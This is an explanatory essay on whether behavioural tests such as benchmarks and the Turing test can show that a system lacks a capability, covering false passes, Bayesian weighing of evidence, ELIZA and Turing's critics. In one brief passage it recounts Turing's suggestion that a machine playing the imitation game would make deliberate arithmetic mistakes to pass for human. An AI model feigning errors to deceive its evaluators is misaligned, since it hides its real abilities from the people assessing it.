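# Can behavioural tests show that a system lacks a capability, and when does other evidence settle it?

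## What a test result can say about a capability

A behavioural test uses only what a system does in response to chosen inputs. Examples include school examinations, the benchmarks (fixed question sets) on which developers score AI models, the puzzles that psychologists set for infants and chimpanzees, and the spoken commands that doctors give to unresponsive patients. The best-known example in computing is the Turing test, based on a 1950 proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing. A judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person.

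Non-behavioural evidence comes from a system's mechanism (the internal process that turns inputs into outputs), construction, training history or physical make-up. Examples include a calculator's source code and a brain scan. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how much behavioural tests can show without such evidence. They disagree most over claims that a system lacks a capability, such as the claim that a system does not understand even though it answers every question well.

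A capability is what a system can do over a stated range of inputs and conditions, even if it doesn't do it on a given occasion. Performance is what the system did on that occasion. Cognitive scientists have distinguished the two since Noam Chomsky's work of 1965, usually calling them "competence" and "performance". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the distinction with a student who succeeds without the knowledge by cheating and another who fails from nerves despite having it.

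Correct answers can also come from some activity other than the one under test. A language model told to answer 57 to whatever comes next will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use this example to argue that a model has a capability when, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". In their thin sense of the word, a model tries to add only if adding explains its output better than any rival activity does. Their check for this is itself behavioural. A model that adds will change its answer when 23 is changed to 24, but not when "+" is changed to "plus". The model told to answer 57 fails this check because it gives the same answer for 24 + 34.

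### Three adding machines

Imagine three machines that take two whole numbers and print an answer. All three are right every time for numbers from 0 to 99.

The table machine holds a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with an output. Each of the two numbers can take 100 values, so the table has 10,000 rows. Given 47 and 38, the machine finds the matching row and prints the output, 85. The carrying machine adds the way children learn to at school. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. The counting machine starts at 47 and counts up by one 38 times. All three print their answers after the same fixed delay, so timing can't be used to tell them apart.

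The three machines give identical answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so an examiner who stays within that range cannot tell them apart. If the examiner asks for 347 + 285, the carrying machine and the counting machine print 632, but the table machine has no row for that sum. Larger sums will never distinguish the carrying machine from the counting machine, because both always answer correctly if they have enough time and storage. The examiner has to look inside to tell those two apart.

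Judged by its answers, whether the table machine lacks addition depends on the range of numbers. It never fails from 0 to 99, but over all whole numbers it fails almost everywhere. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a model which relied on a giant lookup table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not apply its stored answers to novel cases. That objection does not apply between 0 and 99, where there are no novel cases. Harding and Sharadin's account allows that a model that has memorised its answers can have a specific ability in a setting where it never meets an unseen question, while lacking the generic ability. They add that somebody who had memorised every Ming vase in existence could fairly count as able to spot forgeries. So a critic who says that the table machine does not add even 2 and 3 must require more than right answers.

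### Three senses of a capability

People who argue about whether a machine can add, reason or understand a language often mean different things by those words. Some mean only that it succeeds reliably over a range of inputs. *Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) defines "functional understanding" of a task as doing it at least as well as a human expert. In this sense the table machine can add numbers from 0 to 99, and nothing an engineer found inside it could overturn that.

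Others use "capability" to mean success produced by the right kind of process. In this sense, the table machine does not add, because nothing in it works out a sum. (The philosopher Ned Block imagined the same kind of machine for whole conversations.) Success still matters in this sense. Chen, Grimm and colleagues observe in *Machine understanding* that people might hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if that person commonly misapplied it, even if research showed that the person's brain encoded the law. People also disagree about which processes count as right. Millière and Rathkopf reject the demand that a machine do it the human way, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", and ask instead how general and flexible the process is. By that standard, the counting machine and the carrying machine both truly add.

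Scientists can agree on every fact about two systems and still disagree about which understands more, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One retrieves stored measurements and gets 83% of the test items right. The other computes the distance from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. One scientist ranks the first program higher because they consider the score to be the understanding, or a large part of it. Another ranks the second higher because they treat the score only as evidence of what goes on inside, and the formula captures how distance depends on time. More test items of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement.

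A third group means conscious experience. Goldstein and Stanovsky define "conscious understanding" as functional understanding plus subjective experience, and they illustrate the difference with Z, an imaginary chatbot that excels on every present and future test, seemingly without experiencing anything. Few people would say that a system must have experiences to do addition, but the requirement is more plausible for understanding another person's grief, as Chen and colleagues note. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott argues for separating the question of understanding from the question of sentience, because research on language understanding will get nowhere if understanding requires sentience by definition. His argument is about what makes a research programme workable, so someone who cares about experience can accept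 it and still ask whether a system has any.

The different senses of capability call for different evidence. Behaviour bears most directly on reliable success, but a test score covers only the items tested, not the whole range. Knowing the mechanism can help support a claim about the rest. For example, an engineer who has seen the carrying machine's design can predict that it will give 632 for 347 + 285 before anyone types in the sum.

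When a claim is about the process a system uses, the system's mechanism is the direct evidence. Behaviour helps only where rival processes would give different answers, as the table and carrying machines do on three-digit numbers. Training history also helps, because if the test questions appeared in a model's training data, memory is a likely explanation of its score. Conscious experience is harder to assess, because behaviour and mechanism provide little evidence about it without a theory that ties experience to one or the other. No such theory, and no method of measuring experience, is widely accepted. Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest borrowing from the search for neural correlates of consciousness, the patterns of brain activity that accompany experience in living things.

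### False passes and false failures

A test result is a false pass if the system passes but lacks the capability, and a false failure if the system fails but has it.

Harding and Sharadin illustrate several ways a test can produce a false pass with the example of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error. He may have seen these vases before, with their labels. He may be sorting by condition, if the forgeries in this batch happen to be the battered ones. Or he may be guessing correctly by luck, which becomes less plausible with each vase. If he is sorting by condition, he is using a shortcut, a feature of the test items that gives the right answer without the capability under test.

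Better marking does not solve this problem. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a test as sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and as complete if it passes every output that meets the goal. For the adding machines, a marking key that lists the correct sums is both sound and complete. The table machine still gets full marks between 0 and 99, because its answers there are correct. Its score becomes a false pass only when someone reads it as evidence of more than those answers, for instance that the machine can handle larger numbers or that it calculates.

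The standard examples of false failures come from developmental psychology. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know that unsupported objects fall. But Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, cites experiments in which infants watching puppet shows stared measurably longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. This suggests that babies drop toys because of poor motor control. AI models can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the capability, such as ambiguous wording or software that misreads a correct answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a single failed item as an observation and makes a diagnosis only once similar items show a stable pattern.

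### How much a pass or a failure proves

Suppose that 1,000 systems take a test and that half of them have the capability. The pass rate is 90% for systems that have it and 30% for those that lack it.

| | Capability present | Capability absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 450 | 150 (false passes) | 600 |
| Fail | 50 (false failures) | 350 | 400 |

Of the 600 systems that pass, 450 have the capability, which is 75%. Of the 400 that fail, 50 have it, which is 12.5%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same figures for a single system whose chance of having the capability was 0.5 before the test:

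P(capability | pass) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

P(capability | failure) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.125

The strength of a result depends on the ratio between its probability for a capable system and its probability for an incapable one. A pass is three times as likely from a capable system (0.9 against 0.3), so it raises the odds that the system is capable from 1:1 to 3:1. A failure is seven times as likely from an incapable system (0.7 against 0.1), so it lowers the odds from 1:1 to 1:7. With these numbers, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. The conclusion also depends on how common the capability is. If only one system in ten had it, a pass would raise the probability from 0.1 to only 0.25.

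How much a failure lowers the probability that a system has a capability depends on how often capable systems fail the test. If the test is so clumsy that half of them fail, a failure lowers the probability from 0.5 to only about 0.42. If one in a hundred fails, it lowers the probability to about 0.014. Attempts to teach chimpanzees language illustrate the difference. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers did not learn to speak, but that may have been because their vocal tracts were unsuited to English. Researchers then tried sign language with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Firestone considers this second failure stronger evidence that the capability is absent, because signing removed an obstacle that would have stopped even a capable animal.

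This reasoning requires knowing the rates, which are often in dispute for a new kind of system. Examiners have long experience of who passes a bar exam. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, has scored in the top 10% on one, but Chen and colleagues point out that such a score might not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam assesses in people. A rate of 0.3 may be a fair guess for how often an unqualified person passes, but a poor one for a model trained on a large part of the published law. The rates also depend on which sense of the capability is meant. Z passes every test by stipulation, so if a conscious system would also pass them all, the ratio for conscious experience is 1 and no number of passes changes the odds.

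### Why similar items add little

If each pass triples the odds that a system has a capability, two passes raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and three raise it to about 0.96. This calculation holds only when the test items are independent, meaning that once we know whether the system has the capability, its result on one item doesn't help us predict its result on the next.

Passing a second, similar item usually adds little evidence of a capability, because a system that passed the first item by a shortcut will probably pass the second the same way. Suppose the probability that a system has the capability is 0.75 after one pass, and that 95% of capable systems and 90% of incapable ones that passed the first item also pass a near-copy. A second pass then raises the probability only to 0.76. An item on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer provides much stronger evidence. If 90% of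 capable systems and 5% of incapable ones pass that item, a pass raises the probability from 0.75 to about 0.98.

The adding machines are the limiting case. The table machine and the carrying machine are both certain to pass every sum between 0 and 99, so the ratio of those probabilities is exactly 1, and no number of correct answers on these sums can show which of the two is being tested. Correct answers do rule out other candidates, such as a machine that always prints 57, within the first few questions.

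*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) concludes that evaluators have to infer a capability from a variety of performance data, and Trott likewise asks for many different kinds of test. The tests have to include cases where rival explanations of the system's performance predict different results. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. That rule wrongly accepts "The judge thanked the lawyer" as following from "The lawyer thanked the judge", because the two sentences contain the same words. More items from the original tests would have kept BERT's score high, but its performance dropped when researchers wrote items on which its rules gave the wrong answer.

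## The dilemma about observers and behavioural tests

The researchers who wrote new items for BERT had noticed a difference between BERT and a system that understood the sentences, and the original tests had missed it. If nobody had noticed, people would have gone on reading BERT's high scores as a sign of understanding. A critic of behavioural tests can turn these two possibilities into a general argument about any system that passes a test of understanding:

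1. Observers either can or cannot tell a system that understands from one that only imitates understanding.
2. If they cannot, their verdict that the system understands certifies nothing.
3. If they can, they detect a difference between the system that passed and one that understands, so the test missed something.
4. Either way, the test is insufficient.

This version of the dilemma is a reconstruction, but its two halves appear separately in *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay by Julian Michael on whether a language model can learn meaning from text alone. Michael warns that text can seem meaningful to a reader even if the system that produced it understands nothing. He also recalls a 2015 panel with Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. Someone asked her what to conclude if a statistical program passed it, and she replied that the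 challenge would then not be the test its proposers had thought it was.

### The ELIZA effect

The best-known evidence that observers are bad at telling whether a system has a capability comes from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA held typed conversations, usually as a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that the program looks for a keyword, splits the sentence around it and fits the pieces into a stock phrase. For example, it turns "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" by dropping the first three words, changing "you" and "me" to "I" and "you", and adding an opening. It would do the same with "admire" in place of "hate".

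Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" will assume the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA had no such reason, and Weizenbaum observed that the speaker supplied one. People do this for each other too. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, quotes Weizenbaum's comparison with a cocktail party, where guests reply suitably to remarks they haven't fully understood and the conversation carries on. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret and misinterpret a machine.

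*ELIZA* (Bilofsky, 1981), a manual for a home-computer version of the program, reprints a longer discussion in which Weizenbaum reports that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes a more famous story from his 1976 book. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The story is weak evidence about her beliefs, because she could have wanted privacy without believing that the program understood her. It does suggest that she treated the conversation as personal even though she knew what ELIZA was.

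The ELIZA effect is people's readiness to read meaning into text that they know a simple program produced. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* credits Weizenbaum with the name, while *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) credits Douglas Hofstadter. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) describes the same experience with today's chatbots, which feel like people to talk to even when users know they are software. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that users who can't see how a computer could write such replies might go on believing that the chatbot is conscious even after an expert corrects them, because the belief makes sense of what it does.

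Judges who are looking for a machine also make mistakes. At the first Loebner contest, a public Turing test held in 1991, ten judges chatted through eight terminals, six run by programs and two by people. Mark Halpern's 2006 article in The New Atlantis, *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, describes the results. Five judges took the winning program for a human. It relied mainly on ELIZA's technique, and when it repeated a judge's sentence, typing error included, the judge thought it was teasing him. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, some of them because she knew so much.

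These cases show that people misjudge systems in casual conversation, but they can still devise criteria that ELIZA does not meet. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates the probability that a system is conscious under several rival views of consciousness. It includes ELIZA to check whether the views that favour today's language models would also favour any program with slightly human-like behaviour. Under every view, the estimate for ELIZA fell from a starting probability of one in six to 0.03 or less.

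### When observers find no difference

Observers may fail to tell two systems apart because the systems behave alike, or because they behave differently and the observers overlook it. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these explanations in experiments with 3,824 people. Each person read a short story about a topic such as deception or irony, then two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from an AI model. Some were asked to identify the AI's answer and others the human's. The researchers used only correct answers, so nobody could identify the AI by its mistakes about the story.

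The judges' scores are on a scale where 0 means guessing. Against GPT-4, people scored 1.36 when picking out the AI's answer and 1.10 when picking out the human's. Against its successor, GPT-5, they scored only 0.77 and 0.27. The difference between AI and human answers had shrunk but not disappeared. A simple statistical model using features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, still separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92% accuracy. GPT-5, acting as judge, scored 2.09 and 2.01. People were still paying attention to length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers from human ones but did not distinguish GPT-5's.

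Whether "observers cannot tell" is true therefore depends on who the observers are and what they look for. A machine passes the Turing test when judges fail to find a difference between it and a human. According to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), the researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected in 1995 that judges in such a test are asked to "detect nothing". Their failure to find a difference is informative only if they would probably have found one if it existed.

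Premise 2 is true of observers who cannot tell at all whether a system understands, and so accept systems that understand and systems that don't at the same rate. But suppose an observer accepts 90% of the systems that understand and 50% of those that don't. This observer makes many mistakes, yet by Bayes' rule their acceptance raises the probability that a system understands from 0.5 to about 0.64.

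A pass can therefore be evidence that a system understands without guaranteeing it, since a guarantee would require that no system without understanding could pass. If "insufficient" in the argument's conclusion means only "no guarantee", the conclusion is easy to accept, because a test can be useful without a guarantee. Doctors, for example, rely on blood tests that sometimes give false positives. The ELIZA effect doesn't establish the stronger conclusion that a pass gives no support. People's mistakes about ELIZA are a reason to give their impressions less weight, but would justify ignoring those impressions only if they were no better than guesses.

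Observers also don't have to rely on impressions. In the discussion that Bilofsky reprints, Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, rather than keep a conversation going. In his example, a man says that he isn't married and later mentions his wife. A program that followed the conversation could infer that he was divorced or widowed, or perhaps confused. ELIZA discarded almost everything that users typed, so it had little to draw inferences from. An examiner can ask questions that require such inferences and mark the answers without considering how sympathetic the program seems.

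The critic can reply that somebody still has to decide whether drawing these conclusions amounts to understanding, and that people who can't recognise understanding can't decide this. But if nobody can say what would count as understanding, then nobody, including the critic, can say that ELIZA lacks it.

### When observers find a difference

Premise 3 wrongly assumes that there is a difference to detect. A wine taster who can tell Burgundy from Bordeaux may taste two glasses and find that both are Burgundy. Similarly, observers who can tell understanding from imitation may examine a system that passed and conclude that it understands. The premise becomes true if it reads "If they can tell, *and the system lacks understanding*, they detect a difference". But then the argument applies only to systems that lack understanding, and the critic must show by other means that a particular system lacks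 it.

Some differences also have nothing to do with understanding. The judges in Zhao and colleagues' experiments could have picked out many of GPT-5's answers by their heavier punctuation and fewer typing errors, although those answers showed as good a grasp of the stories as the human ones. In the Turing tests reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), one of the best reasons for judging a hidden partner human was that the partner didn't know something. The paper therefore calls the Turing test a test of humanlikeness and treats its results as a complement to other evidence about intelligence. Similarly, three judges noticed how much Clay knew and wrongly concluded that she was a machine.

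Even when the difference is a real lack of understanding, it matters how observers found it. Researchers exposed BERT's rules of thumb with new test items, and Weizenbaum's question about the wife would expose ELIZA. In both cases, a later behavioural test reveals what an earlier one missed, which counts against the earlier test and in favour of the later one. Supporters of demanding tests can accept this. *Language Writ Large* (2024), for example, takes the Turing test to concern what a system can do over a lifetime, not in a 20-minute contest with ten judges. To condemn all behavioural tests, a critic needs a difference that no behaviour would reveal.

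It is easy to mistake a weaker claim for this one. The weaker claim is that for every test, some system without understanding would pass it. The stronger claim is that some system without understanding would pass every test. In logical notation, with *T* for tests and *S* for systems without understanding:

- Weaker: ∀*T* ∃*S* (*S* passes *T*)
- Stronger: ∃*S* ∀*T* (*S* passes *T*)

The weaker claim does not imply the stronger one, as table machines show. A table with 10,000 rows passes any test on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and a table with a million rows passes any test on numbers up to 999. A builder who knows the largest number in a test in advance can always make a big enough table. But no single table passes every test, because each table is finite and an examiner who chooses the questions after it is built can ask for a sum it doesn't contain. Anyone who holds the stronger claim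 needs a separate argument, such as Ned Block's, which relies on an imaginary lookup table large enough for whole conversations.

### What entitles a critic to say that understanding is missing?

Suppose a critic claims that a system lacks understanding and that nothing it could do would reveal this. If observers can't tell understanding from imitation, neither a favourable nor an unfavourable verdict from them is evidence about whether the system understands. The critic then has a reason to suspend judgement, but none to deny that the system understands.

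Thought experiments can hide this problem. Halpern imagines a man with no mathematical ability who secretly owns the world's only table of sines, the ratios used in trigonometry, and makes a living selling values from it. His customers take him for a brilliant mathematician. Readers know he isn't one because Halpern tells them about the table. To find out, the customers would have to discover the table or ask the man something it doesn't contain. ELIZA's critics have both kinds of evidence, since they can read its rules and also ask it to draw a conclusion.

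A critic who has neither can still explain away every pass. Michael calls the unreliability of appearances a potential "grand excuse", because a sceptic can use it to dismiss any behaviour as not showing true understanding. He thinks it reasonable to suspect the test when a system suddenly does very well on it, but points out that someone who always responds this way has shut out all evidence. He also says that readers who are unmoved by language models' successes should be just as sceptical about failures like the ones that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller printed. They had taken wrong answers to simple arithmetic questions by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as signs that it didn't know what its sentences meant.

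Probability theory supports a version of his point. Before a test, the probability that a system understands must equal the average of its possible values after the test, weighted by how likely each result is. In the earlier example, 60% of systems passed, a pass raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.75 and a failure lowered it to 0.125:

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5

Now suppose a critic says that a failure would lower the probability to 0.125 but a pass would leave it at 0.5. The average is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.35, which doesn't match the critic's starting value of 0.5. If a failure would lower the probability of understanding, a pass must raise it, though not necessarily by the same amount. A critic who expects almost any system to pass can say that a pass raises the probability only slightly, but not that it makes no difference.

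*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes the "AI effect", the opposite of the ELIZA effect, in which people assume that a task needs intelligence until a machine does it, and then decide that it never did. According to the paper, Turing showed an early awareness of both tendencies when he wrote in 1948 that we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. The paper suggests that this is why he wanted judges who were not experts on machines. Weizenbaum described the same reaction among programmers, who think "I could have written that" once they see how a program works, and stop calling it intelligent.

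An explanation of how a system works shows that it lacks understanding only if the explanation reveals that something necessary for understanding is missing. Otherwise, a complete science of the brain would show that people understand nothing. ELIZA's rules meet this condition if understanding a remark requires keeping and using the information in it, because ELIZA kept so little of that information. A critic who relies on the mechanism of a more complex system also has to say what that system is missing.

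### The adding machines and three ways out

The adding machines show that whether the argument succeeds depends on the claim under test. If the claim is only that a machine gives correct sums from 0 to 99, an examiner can establish it by checking them all, even if she can't tell the table machine from the carrying machine, so premise 2 fails. If the claim covers larger numbers, the test on smaller ones was insufficient, but showing this takes another behavioural test, with a sum such as 347 + 285.

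The critic is right that correct answers are not enough to show that the machine works out its sums from 0 to 99. But two machines can differ in ways that their behaviour doesn't reveal without either lacking a capability. The carrying machine and the counting machine give the same answer to every sum, so to show that one of them can't add, a critic would need a reason why adding requires one method and excludes the other.

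Philosophers and AI researchers have three main ways out of the dilemma. One is to deny that anything could be missing from a system that behaves in every respect as if it understands. Turing's reply to doubters of his test, that behaviour is also our evidence for other people's minds, points this way. On this view, a difference that no behaviour could reveal is not a difference in understanding, and the hard question is how much behaviour is enough to show understanding.

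Others accept that two systems could behave identically although only one understands, as Block's lookup table is meant to show. They agree with the critic that no behavioural test is sufficient, and they also look for evidence in the system's mechanism. They have to say which mechanisms count as understanding, and why.

Another view is that a lack of understanding always shows in behaviour eventually, even if no test so far has exposed it. Bender and Koller defend it with the story of an octopus that learns English by listening in on an undersea cable and finally gives itself away. As Michael points out, they claim only that some test would expose such a system, so no result on any particular test can refute them. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance which test the system will fail.

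## The view that behaviour is enough

Some people who rely on behaviour deny that anything could be missing behind it. Others claim only that behaviour can be good enough evidence of understanding without a look inside. Both positions owe much to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test. In it, Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a question about a game.

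In the game's first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* argues that he meant the machine to pass for a human, not specifically for a woman.

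Turing wanted to judge intellectual abilities separately from physical ones, so the players type their answers, which hides their voices and bodies. Typing also lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and after about 30 seconds gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game well would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away. A system that adds perfectly well can therefore give a wrong answer in this game.

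*Turing's Brainchild*, an introduction to Turing's paper, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it easy to see whether the ball went through. People may doubt that the test is a good replacement for the question of whether machines can think, but they can at least agree on whether a machine has passed.

### Jefferson's sonnet

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had set a different standard in a 1949 lecture. He would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. A machine that wrote a perfect sonnet without thoughts or emotions would fail this standard.

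Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means you can be sure that a machine thinks only by being that machine, and that another person thinks only by being that person. Each of us would then have to doubt everyone else's mind, a position called solipsism. He wrote that people avoid endless argument about this through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most of Jefferson's supporters to accept the game as a test rather than become solipsists.

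Turing's reply shows that a lack of direct access to a machine's thoughts is no reason to deny that it has any, because we lack the same access to one another's. It doesn't show that any machine thinks, and it doesn't address everything in Jefferson's lecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two further ideas in the lecture, that a mind must be aware of itself and that it must have emotions. The encyclopedia suggests that Turing could have accepted both and maintained that a suitable machine would have self-awareness and emotions too.

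Turing also described what good evidence would look like. Oral exams are already used to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's cheerful Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind being compared to Christmas. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

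Jefferson had said that a machine could easily be made to signal feelings it didn't have. Turing accepted this for a machine that played a recording of someone reading a sonnet, but doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it answered follow-up questions well. Each question depends on the previous answer, so the machine can't rely on a prepared speech.

### A definition, a guarantee or evidence?

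Several readers have taken Turing to define thinking as success in the game, but Jack Copeland rejects this reading in his 2004 introduction to the paper. Turing called the game a "criterion" for thinking, and in 1952 he said that he was not trying to give a definition. He also allowed that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the game for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an intelligent machine that refuses to lie, which would lose if asked whether it was a machine.

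Passing the Turing test might be sufficient for thinking even if it isn't necessary. Copeland compares passing to breathing without help, which shows that someone is alive, although a person can be alive without it. He adds that Turing needed the link between passing and thinking to hold only in the actual world, not in every world we can imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a weaker reading, in which passing raises the probability that a system is intelligent, and notes that Turing stated his own forecast in percentages. On this reading, the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the interrogator and the human opponent are, and how many separate games the machine plays.

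These readings differ in what would refute them. A single possible system that passed without thinking would refute a definition or a logical guarantee. Block's lookup table for whole conversations is such a system, if it doesn't think. The claim about evidence would survive, because it requires only that such systems be rare among those that pass. Its defenders can add that nobody could build a table of that size.

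### Dennett on cheap questions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in a 1985 chapter, reprinted as *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004), that a typed conversation is demanding enough to serve as evidence of intelligence. He held that nothing could pass this test with a determined questioner who was free to ask anything unless it could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things. The questioner therefore doesn't have to test those abilities one by one.

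His reason is that a short question can draw on a great deal of knowledge. In one of his examples, borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, a committee refuses a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Readers take "they" to be the group. If "advocated" becomes "feared", they take it to be the committee. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about committees, parades and violence to choose correctly. An examiner can invent such a question about any subject in seconds, and the machine's builder can't know in advance which one to prepare for.

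Dennett also described trying out CYRUS, a program that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, the former American secretary of state. It could report on Vance's meetings and travels. When Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it could not answer yes or no, although it answered similar questions well. A demonstration limited to the questions its programmers expected would not have revealed this gap. For the same reason, Dennett's defence covers only unrestricted questioning, not contests that limit the subject or discourage trick questions.

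The argument assumes that a system could not do well by recalling stored answers. A program of the 1980s had no stored answers to most of the puzzles a judge might invent. A modern language model has learned from so much text that a well-known puzzle and its solution may have appeared in it many times. The examiner can write new questions, but the old ones test less than they used to.

### Harnad's ladder

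Conversation leaves out most of what people do. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad therefore treats the typed test as one of five levels, which differ in how much of a human being a system must match.

| Level | What the system must match |
|---|---|
| t1 | One part of human ability, such as playing chess |
| T2 | Everything a person can do by exchanging written messages |
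| T3 | Everything a person can do in words and in the physical world |
| T4 | All of that, plus the internal workings of the brain and body |
| T5 | Every physical property, including what the body is made of |

At T2 the system is a pen pal, for a lifetime if necessary. Harnad thinks that even a pen pal needs more than verbal ability, since someone might enclose a photograph with a letter and ask about the blue object in it. He argues that words get their meaning from how we interact with the things they refer to, so we have more reason to think a system understands what it writes if it can see and handle objects. He also accepts the philosopher John Searle's objection to systems that pass T2 merely by running a program, which is that a person could follow the program's rules by hand and write letters in Chinese without understanding any Chinese.

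Harnad concludes that T3 is the right level for a science of the mind. He grants that some details of the brain must be essential to having a mind and that others are not, but says there is no way of knowing which. To support this, he imagines that you have had nine close friends for 40 years and learn today that all of them are artificial. Three match people only in behaviour, three also match in their internal workings, and three match in every physical respect. Harnad says you could not safely deprive any of them of civil rights.

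Most readers will probably agree, but the example doesn't show that they are certain all nine have minds. Depriving a person of rights is so wrong that even a moderate chance that someone has a mind would be a reason not to do it. Harnad himself says no test can prove that a system has a mind.

The claim that nobody can know which details of the brain matter also seems too strong. Doctors can learn which injuries leave a patient unable to follow a conversation and which don't. Harnad could answer that they learn this by observing what patients say and do, so behaviour is still the basis for deciding which internal details matter. Even so, once doctors know how injuries affect behaviour, they can use a scan to learn something about a patient whose behaviour they can't observe.

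### Attributing understanding because it works

A pragmatist defence starts from why we attribute beliefs and desires to one another. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models* that doing so makes behaviour intelligible and lets us predict it. If we see someone running towards a bus stop, we suppose they want to catch the bus and expect them to wave at the driver. We don't need to know what their neurons are doing. Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the "intentional stance".

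van Dijk and colleagues apply the same standard to language models. It may help a user to suppose that a model "knows" how to do something or has confused two things, because this tells the user what to ask next. For a Mars rover, by contrast, engineers who want to land it do better with physics. In their view, whether to attribute understanding depends on how useful the attribution is, not on whether understanding is an actual property of the system.

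This standard can count against a system as well as for it. Someone who supposes that the table machine understands addition will wrongly expect it to answer 347 + 285. But the standard doesn't always favour behaviour over mechanism, since an engineer who has seen the table will better predict what the machine will do. Van Dijk and colleagues don't object to looking inside language models, and they accept that scientists may have their own reasons to avoid mental terms, for example if those terms fit badly with research on the brain.

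A description can also be useful without being true. An office worker may find it helpful to say that the printer wants paper without believing that it wants anything. A critic who asks whether a language model really understands is asking which useful descriptions of it are true. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that critics rarely explain what "real" understanding is and that nobody can observe it from outside, in people or machines. That is a good reason to ask the critic for a clearer claim, but it doesn't answer a critic who has already made one, such as the claim that a machine looks up its answers instead of working them out.

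### What else we know about other people

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) sets out a more serious objection to Turing's comparison between machines and other people. When a person tells us that they are in pain, other facts support the inference from what they say to what they feel. They have a nervous system and a body that can be injured, they learned as a child what pain is, and they share our evolutionary history. With a machine, we have only its words to go on.

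A pass that triples the odds raises the probability for a machine from 0.1 to only 0.25, as in the earlier calculation. If what we know about human beings already puts the probability for a person at 0.99, the same pass raises it to about 0.997. An examiner can therefore treat a person and a machine differently after identical conversations without accepting solipsism.

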